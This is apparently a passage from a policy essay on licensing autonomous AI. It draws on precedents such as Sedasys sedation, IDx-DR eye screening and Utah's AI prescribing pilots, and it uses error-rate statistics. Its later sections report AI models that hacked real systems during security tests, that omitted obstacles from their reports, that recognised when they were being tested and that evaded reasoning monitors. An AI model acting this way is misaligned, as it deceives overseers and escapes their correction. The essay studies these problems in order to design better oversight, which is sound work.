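Accounts of why Sedasys failed differ. *Case study*, a summary by the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, attributes the failure to both the anaesthesiologists' opposition and the machine's limits. Mahmoud and Mason (2018), both anaesthesiologists, do not mention the opposition in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*. They say the machine could lower the dose by itself but not raise it, worked too slowly for short procedures, and was approved for no more than moderate sedation. The last limit mattered commercially because many doctors and patients were used to deeper sedation. In *High Incidence of Burst Suppression during Propofol Sedation for Outpatient Colonoscopy*,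 118 of 119 patients sedated in the ordinary way reached a depth consistent with general anaesthesia.

The two accounts overlap, because some of the limits were conditions of approval. In Abbott's terms, the machine was allowed only a subordinate role, and in that role it could not save hospitals enough money.

Sedasys counts against the shortage explanation. The gastroenterologist in the newspaper report had trouble finding an anaesthesiologist at his short-staffed Ohio hospital, but the FDA allowed the machine to be used only with an anaesthesia professional on site. Clinics without one therefore could not use it, though they had the most to gain from it.

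The Sedasys case also shows that countable errors are only part of the explanation. Detecting a problem quickly makes autonomy safer only if someone present can fix it. Sedasys sounded an alarm within moments of a problem, so its failures were easier to detect than a missed smear. But a patient who stops breathing needs help within minutes, while a woman with a missed precancer usually has years in which another test can find it.

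### Eye screening where no specialist was looking

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so people with it need regular eye examinations. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina in a primary care clinic without a doctor interpreting them. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls it the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any specialty, although AutoPap had been clearing some cervical smears without human review for 20 years. The evidence came from 900 primary care patients in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). The software detected 87.2 per cent of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of the rest. An FDA official quoted in Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy* said that about half of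 patients did not see an eye doctor each year. The manufacturer accepts liability by contract. Authorisation did not lead to wide use. In records of nearly five million Americans with diabetes, described in *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Hutton, 2024), 0.09 per cent had received an AI eye examination by the end of 2023.

The software brings eye doctors patients they would not otherwise see. If 1,000 people are screened and 100 have more than mild disease, then at the trial's rates the software refers 87 of those 100, plus 84 people who do not need a referral. If half of the 1,000 would never have booked an eye examination, many of those 171 referrals are new business. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* lists doctors' failure to refer patients as one reason screening falls short, and a machine in the clinic also helps with this problem.

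Screening without a specialist can miss other diseases, because the software looks for only one. Harvard Public Health gives the example of choroidal melanoma, a cancer inside the eye, which a doctor might notice and the algorithm would not. In 2020, American radiologists made a similar argument about secondary findings. The argument is weaker for eye screening, because a patient who sees no eye doctor has nobody to notice the melanoma either. In a randomised trial of young people with diabetes, all of those offered AI screening at the clinic completed an eye examination, compared with 22 per cent of those referred elsewhere, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*.

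### Is autonomy easier where it displaces nobody?

AI has mostly been allowed to work alone where it doesn't displace a professional. Autoland takes over when the pilot cannot fly, and legal chatbots often serve people who would have had no lawyer. Proposals to let one pilot fly alone during cruise, which would displace the relief pilots on long flights, have stalled. Groups whose work is closer to the machine's also want more control over it. The Canadian Association of Optometrists, whose members examine the eyes of people with diabetes, supports AI screening under a national strategy in which optometrists "supervise" and "interpret" it.

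Britain offers a better test than the United States because people there were already grading the photographs. England's programme screened 2.2 million people in 2017–18, and up to three people graded each set of photographs. Retinal Physician describes an evaluation of eight AI products on about 200,000 English screening visits. The products detected between 95.8 and 99.5 per cent of cases of the most sight-threatening form of the disease, compared with 96.4 per cent for the first human grader. The best product could have removed 77 per cent of visits from the graders' queue. England still uses human graders, but Scotland, which also had them, adopted automated triage in 2011.

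England has reasons for caution besides protecting jobs. The products' false alarm rates on healthy eyes ranged from 4.3 to 61.4 per cent, so a bad purchase could add work, and most of the products lack prospective studies of use inside a screening programme. It is also hard to infer much from displacement, because software that displaces trained staff has to match them. Where it displaces nobody, the alternative is usually no service, and software that misses 13 cases in 100 is plainly better than that. The same evidence therefore makes a stronger case for the software in an American clinic without an eye doctor than in England, even if nobody is protecting a job.

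The Scottish system and AutoPap show that a machine can be allowed even when it displaces workers. Both took over first-line work that doctors had largely delegated to other staff. Those staff had less influence over the decision than a medical college has, and their supervisors kept the difficult cases.

A machine that displaces nobody is also harder to sell, because it saves no wages. England's health service already pays graders, so it could save an estimated £8 million to £10 million a year by letting AI sort the photographs. An American clinic with no eye service has to find money for a camera, the software and staff time to offer a new service. This may be one reason why use in the records Hutton describes stayed at about 58 examinations per 100,000 patients from 2021 to 2023.

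### When the experts have a stake

Evidence and interest are hard to separate because professions supply much of the knowledge needed to judge their replacements. The FDA used two scales written by the American Society of Anesthesiologists to define which patients Sedasys could sedate, and how deeply. The agency had good reason to use them, since the society is expert in sedation. *ASA Launches Response to FDA's Approval of SEDASYS Sedation System*, in Becker's ASC Review, reports that after the approval the society planned to send its chief executive and chief advocacy officer to discuss supervision, training and follow-up studies with Johnson & Johnson. Those studies could have ended the requirement to keep an anaesthesia professional on site.

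The choice of comparison can settle a trial's result before it begins. Johnson & Johnson compared Sedasys with nurses giving midazolam, which was then the standard of care. *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative*, in Becker's ASC Review, reports that after rejecting the machine, the FDA asked for data with anaesthesiologists in the control group, and the company replied that the agency had never raised this before. Both comparisons are defensible. Comparing the machine with current care tests whether patients would be better off than they are now, while comparing it with anaesthesiologists tests whether it can do what a specialist does. Specialists will naturally consider the second test more important, and they may be right when only specialists normally give the drug.

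Experience can also skew an honest expert's judgement. An anaesthesiologist hears about sedation given by others when it goes wrong and somebody calls for help, but not about the hundreds of patients who woke up and went home. Companies have the opposite bias, with more money behind it. Vara paid for the study it cites most, and aircraft manufacturers did not describe their new cockpit systems to the researchers assessing solo flight.

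### Protecting patients or protecting income

The best case that resistance protects the public starts with a question a critic of Sedasys asked on the medical website KevinMD (2013). If a patient's oxygen falls and the machine stops the drug, who in the room can keep the airway open until the patient recovers? Patients react very differently to the same dose, and propofol, unlike midazolam, has no antidote. The FDA, which had no anaesthesia fees to lose, reached a similar conclusion after the trial recorded episodes of deeper sedation than intended. None of the 496 patients assigned to Sedasys died or went to hospital, but a trial that small cannot rule out a true rate of such outcomes as high as one in 165. Practitioners who have dealt with rare emergencies may be the only people in the debate who take them seriously enough. Pilots make the same argument about a colleague who collapses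 at the controls.

The best argument that the line protects income is that the anaesthesiologists' society also resisted competition from nurse anaesthetists, who train to manage an airway and whom the FDA later accepted as the professional on site for Sedasys. The American Society of Anesthesiologists' *ASA Responds to Negative New York Times Editorial* (2010) describes the society's letter campaign against an editorial that favoured letting nurses give anaesthesia independently. A lot of money was also at stake. Anaesthesia for American colonoscopies cost an estimated $1.1 billion in 2009, and fees could reach $2,000 for one patient, while Sedasys cost $150 to $200. The society could reply that doctors train for longer and handle complications better, which researchers can test.

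Each side can cite figures from the results so far. *Nurse-Administered Sedation in Digestive Endoscopy*, a review, found that ten of twelve studies reported complications, all minor, in fewer than 2.5 per cent of patients. *Impact of Non‐Anesthesiologist‐Administered Propofol Sedation for Outpatient Endoscopy in the Healthcare System* compared colonoscopies with and without an anaesthesiologist. Problems were less common without one (1.8 per cent against 3.5 per cent), but more common after the researchers matched similar patients (3.5 per cent against 0.6 per cent). Neither difference was statistically significant, and the matched figures are based on ten patients with problems.

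A better test is whether a practitioner body will name, in advance, a result that would change its mind. The FDA did this for Sedasys. It asked for two studies, one showing that staff answered every alarm across 866 patients, and another showing that anaesthesia professionals had to rescue no more than one patient in 7,430. If both had succeeded, the agency could have dropped the on-site requirement. FDA's *Post-Approval Studies (PAS) Database* lists both as terminated, and the first had enrolled 51 patients, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Sedasys Post Approval Study Users Response to System Alarms*. The restriction made the machine less attractive to buy, and because it sold poorly, nobody finished the studies that might have lifted the restriction. A practitioner body concerned mainly with safety would have had reason to help finish them, whatever results it expected.

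American radiologists passed part of this test in 2020, when they asked for software to be as safe as a physician. The pilots' unions and the College of American Pathologists have not said what result would satisfy them. They may believe that no trial could measure what their members do, so their silence does not prove that they are protecting income.

Changing how practitioners are paid would test the motive more directly. A health service could guarantee radiologists or anaesthetists their usual income during a trial of autonomous AI, and promise that nobody would lose their job because of it. Objections that then disappeared would have been mainly about money. Researchers could also compare salaried doctors with doctors paid per case, provided the two groups treat similar patients. If both groups objected equally to the same machine, lost fees would be a poor explanation, and regulators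 would have more reason to examine closely the failures those doctors describe.

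## Which of these arrangements could work for general-purpose AI

AutoPap could only sort cervical smears, whereas a general-purpose agent can draft a contract and reconcile a hospital's accounts, taking many steps before anyone looks at the result. No existing body could license such an agent for everything it can do, but regulators could still let it work alone on particular tasks. Utah's trial of software that prescribes acne treatment shows how they might do this.

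### What made the earlier permissions workable

| Condition | Where an earlier arrangement met it | What changes with a general-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|
| A bounded task | TCAS only tells pilots how to climb or descend | It accepts work in any field |
| A known error rate | NeoPath supplied data on about 31,500 smears | The rate differs from task to task |
| Outcomes that later reveal mistakes | Breast screening programmes count interval cancers | Nobody may ever learn that a plan or summary was wrong |
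| A fallback | Radiologists resume reading if Vara's monitoring finds a problem | Someone must take over half-finished work |
| An accountable party | IDx-DR's maker accepts liability | Several companies may share the blame |
| An authority able to withdraw permission | The FAA ended the single-pilot exemption for Citation jets | The public can go on using the same model |

Regulators can restore the boundary by granting permission for a task instead of a model. A clinic might let a model renew prescriptions on its own, while a lawyer checks everything the same model writes about leases. Regulators can also restrict a specific action. Under California's guidance, a law firm's agent may revise a pleading many times but may not file it, and a court can enforce that rule without understanding how the agent works.

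Error rates are harder to establish. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase per year.

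No regulator would license a pilot or a laboratory machine that succeeded half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that time horizons were about five times shorter when models had to succeed 80 per cent of the time rather than half the time. If that ratio still holds, a 27-hour horizon shrinks to about five hours, and the model still fails at one in five tasks of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that there is no figure for 99 per cent because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

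Some mistakes are also hard to recognise afterwards. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. They could judge this because designing evaluations is their job, but a company that uses an AI agent because it lacks such staff might have adopted them.

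A fallback requires people who can still do the work, and an employer that has replaced its experts with agents may not have any. Taking over from an agent can also be harder than taking over from a radiology AI. A radiologist can take an unread mammogram and start from the beginning, but someone who takes over from an agent after nine hours must first find out which emails it has sent and which files it has changed.

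Accountability is easier to carry over to general-purpose AI. A legislature can decide in advance who must compensate an injured person, even if the model's developer, the company that built a product on it and the employer that used the product blame one another.

Withdrawing an AI's permission to do a task works only if the regulator controls a step the task depends on. A pharmacist will not supply a prescription-only medicine on a chatbot's advice, so a state can stop an AI from prescribing by cancelling its permission. But a tenant can get advice about a lease directly from a chatbot, so cancelling permission would not by itself stop the advice.

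### Utah's acne pilot

*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes a one-year pilot, begun in Utah in October 2026, in which software from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. Adults in Utah submit images of their face and answer clinical questions in an app, and the software chooses from treatments the company has approved in advance. It can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, and the pilot excludes severe acne. Prices start at $4.99 a month (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026).

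Physicians' oversight loosens in three stages.

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the software issues prescriptions by itself, and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample every week.

The second stage is a useful compromise that none of the four professions' arrangements included. A physician still reviews every case, but a day late. The delay rarely matters with a skin cream, because the physician can call the patient and change the treatment, but the arrangement would be a poor one for a drug whose first dose could kill.

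Utah's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), also meets several of the six conditions. It relaxes state rules for 12 months and only for the services in Nolla's proposal. Nolla may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the software's authorised outputs. State-vetted auditors can examine the company's data. These terms are stricter than the Utah Supreme Court working group's proposal for legal software, in which the main safeguard would be a set of warnings.

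The agreement doesn't suspend federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the software is a medical device and, if so, whether it needs FDA review. Federal law may also reserve prescribing to licensed humans. A company with a state's permission may therefore still not know whether its product is legal.

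Doctors had already objected to an earlier Utah pilot, in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The pilot covers 192 medications, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April 2026 the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal, and promised to involve the board more in future pilots. Nolla says it worked with the board before launching.

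The state's reply was accurate about the first phase but did not settle the main disagreement, because the pilot is meant to end those approvals. Utah has since approved three new pilots, including Nolla's, that could eventually provide medicines or care plans without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*).

The state's choice of measures will determine whether the reviews resolve anything. Doctronic must report the results of physicians' reviews, along with patients' satisfaction and the time a renewal takes. Satisfaction and speed show whether the service is convenient, but not whether patients get the right medicine.

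Utah also has to decide what counts as an error. Nolla says that licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its software's recommendations. If they disagree with 4 per cent, the first 100 patients should produce about four disagreements, and the chance of seeing none is below 2 per cent. Some disagreements will be harmless, since two dermatologists may prefer different creams. But if the company decides which were harmless after seeing the cases, it can make almost any record look free of errors. An independent physician should define an error before the first case.

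### How much a clean record proves

The software could be unsafe even if physicians find no serious error among the first 100 patients. If it made a serious error in one in 50 cases, there would still be a 13 per cent chance of none in 100 patients.

Statisticians use the "rule of three" to estimate how high the true rate could be. If the error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is:

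(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest rate reasonably compatible with a clean record is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the upper limit at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The figure of one in 165 for the 496 patients in the Sedasys trial also comes from this rule.

| Reviewed cases with no errors | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 per cent |
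| 500 | 0.6 per cent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent |
| 30,000 | 0.01 per cent, or one in 10,000 |

A single error among the 500 would raise the limit from 0.6 to about 0.95 per cent. These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. But because it could also be close to the limit, a few hundred cases can justify letting software choose an acne cream, but not letting it prescribe something that kills one patient in 1,000 when the choice is wrong.

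A physician who reviewed 50 prescriptions a week would need more than 11 years to review 30,000, and Utah's pilot lasts one year. A weekly sample of that size is better at detecting a sudden failure than at proving that a failure is rare.

Reviewing an agent's work takes far longer than reviewing a prescription. If a physician needs two minutes to review an acne prescription, 30,000 reviews take 1,000 hours. If a reviewer needs two hours to check a project that would have taken a person a day or more, 30,000 reviews take 60,000 hours, or a year's work for about 33 people. The employer would need another 30,000 reviews for a different kind of project.

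### Similar cases

The rule of three assumes that the reviewed cases resemble later ones. Nolla's first patients volunteered for a new app, and later patients may have darker skin, more complicated histories or a different condition that looks like acne. The company can watch for such changes because every patient answers similar questions.

An agent's assignments vary much more. Suppose an employer reviews 500 assignments, 25 from each of 20 kinds of work, and finds no errors. The upper limit on the overall error rate is 0.6 per cent, but only if the mix of work stays the same. For any one kind of work, with only 25 assignments reviewed, the upper limit is about 11 per cent.

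Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested how well benchmark scores predict performance at a real job. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. A November update, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

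A licence based on the index would therefore have treated two quite different systems as equals. Rankings also change from one field to another. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that an earlier OpenAI model did better than its Anthropic rival in mathematics but worse in software.

Epoch's tasks come from a single organisation, and its staff were judging how well AI could do their own jobs, which gives them the same conflict of interest as any profession. But they rated two Claude models at a contractor's level for analysing a data centre, so they did not mark everything down.

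A further problem is that a strict regulator would restart the count of clean cases with every new version. Epoch named Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra as the leading models on 26 October, and both had successors by the middle of November. Even if a version lasted three months, there would be only about 650 reviews of it at 50 a week, enough for a limit of 0.46 per cent. A company could avoid restarting the count by keeping an older version for licensed work, as laboratories and airlines do with certified equipment, but it would lose the newer model's improvements in that work.

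### Reviewers who notice errors

A clean record can also mean that the reviewer missed the errors. If reviewers notice only a share d of them, the upper limit on the error rate after n cases with no errors found becomes 3/(n × d). The English breast screening readers caught about 39 per cent of the cancers that the software had missed. If Utah's physicians caught 40 per cent of bad prescriptions, a clean record would be consistent with an error rate of up to 7.5 per cent after 100 patients and 1.5 per cent after 500.

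Reviewers can also fail to look at the right cases, as Anthropic did in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how its Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought this could have happened, and disclosed three incidents in July. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January.

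Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test of the search. A search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time. A weekly sample would also miss any cases that the company's records omit.

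AI reviewers can read millions of transcripts, which people cannot, but they may share the blind spots of the system they review. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. An agent can also make a reviewer's job harder by leaving out what went wrong. A reviewer who doesn't know that a file was missing, for example, may approve a report that seems complete. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file. Added instructions in its coding product substantially reduced these omissions.

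### Behaviour when nobody is watching

The third assumption was hardly an issue with earlier machines, since a system like AutoPap could not distinguish an FDA trial from routine use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reported more signs that the model recognized when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common in Anthropic's models than the company believes.

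A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave worse outside it, but that possibility makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence about ordinary use, and more tests of the same kind won't fix that. Reviewing real cases afterwards helps because the cases needn't show whether a human will review them. Utah's third stage could work this way if physicians chose the sample after the software had issued the prescriptions. Nolla's software also has little room to misbehave because it can only choose from a fixed list.

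METR examined this problem when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

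The reasoning about catastrophic harm matters for any licence, even one where the risk is as minor as a wrong skin cream. If a regulator grants permission because a system is not capable enough to do serious harm, the permission should expire when the system becomes more capable. With time horizons growing tenfold a year, a 12-month permit on those grounds would be too long.

### One field at a time

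The best-known case for treating AI like earlier technologies is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish inventing a capability from adopting it, and expect adoption to be slow where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations need time to test a system and change how they work. They also expect more jobs to consist of directing and supervising AI. On this view, Utah's approach could extend to general-purpose systems through many separate permissions, each controlled by people who know the field.

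Kapoor told MIT Technology Review in November that he was not surprised by the models' weakness on METR's open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. Epoch's results also support him, because models that lead the benchmarks still fall short of an employee's standard.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, disagreed in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It argued that people were already adopting AI quickly, even for high-stakes work, and that AI would not remain an ordinary tool.

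The four professions give some support to both, since the need for approval has slowed the use of machines in medicine and aviation but not of chatbots that answer legal questions. Permission by field can therefore govern prescriptions, court filings and aircraft, but it does little about advice. It is also slow: NeoPath needed more than a year to return to the FDA panel with better data. That delay was no problem for a machine that stayed the same in the meantime, but an agent's developer may release several new versions in that time.

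### Oversight that exists on paper

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people often cannot do the checking these policies expect. The requirement then gives false assurance, because an agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to the person overseeing it. Green wanted agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

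Experiments on automation bias support Green's claim that human reviewers miss errors. They support his claim that agencies use the review requirement to defend themselves less directly, because they don't measure what agencies do. His argument is also about government decisions such as benefits and bail, where an agency can choose not to use an algorithm at all. If the state made the same choice about general-purpose AI, a person with acne and no dermatologist would lose a source of help.

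Utah's first stage would have the most trouble passing his test. A physician who approves 100 prescriptions in a row may have checked them carefully or clicked through them, and the record looks the same either way. The state could find out by planting errors among the drafts, as a hospital could do with its radiologists. If physicians caught most of the planted errors, their approval of the other drafts would be much stronger evidence that those drafts were sound.

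Green's objection is stronger for AI agents because the person signing off has more work to check. A person can look at a whole mammogram, but few will retrace 27 hours of an agent's work.

### Who could license a general system?

Professional regulators can grant and withdraw permission, but most know only their own field. A medical board can judge a prescription but has no particular skill in testing a model that also writes software. Utah's AI office brings in other agencies for each pilot, which suits a single task. But if one agent worked in medicine, law and finance, several authorities would each see part of its record, and none would be responsible for a fault that affected all three.

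METR has more of the technical skill but no legal power. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that every leading AI company give outside evaluators such as METR continuing access much like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, whom the banks cannot dismiss. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR is too small, that it has close social ties to the companies' staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

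METR's November work at Anthropic illustrates the limits of outside evaluation. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to keep it from competitors. The evaluators could still publish their main conclusions about risk. METR's companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

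Companies have good reasons to protect trade secrets, and the FDA keeps those secrets while still seeing the evidence and deciding whether to allow a product. When aircraft manufacturers declined to describe their new systems, the missing information counted against single-pilot flying. METR can publicly disagree with Anthropic about a threshold, but Anthropic wrote the threshold and decides how to respond.

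Outside evaluation has some value, though Gyges treats it as worthless. Anthropic found its fourth security incident while gathering transcripts to share with METR, so having to prepare for an outsider helped expose something the company's own search had missed. It is also not unusual for inspectors to have close ties to the organizations they inspect. The College of American Pathologists inspects its own members' laboratories, but it can withdraw their accreditation, and METR has no equivalent sanction.

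A legislature could combine these strengths without creating a licence for general intelligence. It could let an existing regulator approve an agent for one task, require the developer to show its evidence to a technical evaluator, and have practitioners judge a random sample of the work. Practitioners are needed because, as at Epoch, only people who do a job can easily tell acceptable work from work that merely looks finished. But they might have a conflict of interest, because the agent they are judging could replace them. The regulator could reduce that conflict by paying them the same whatever they find, and by giving some cases to reviewers from another state who do not know whether a person or a machine did the work.
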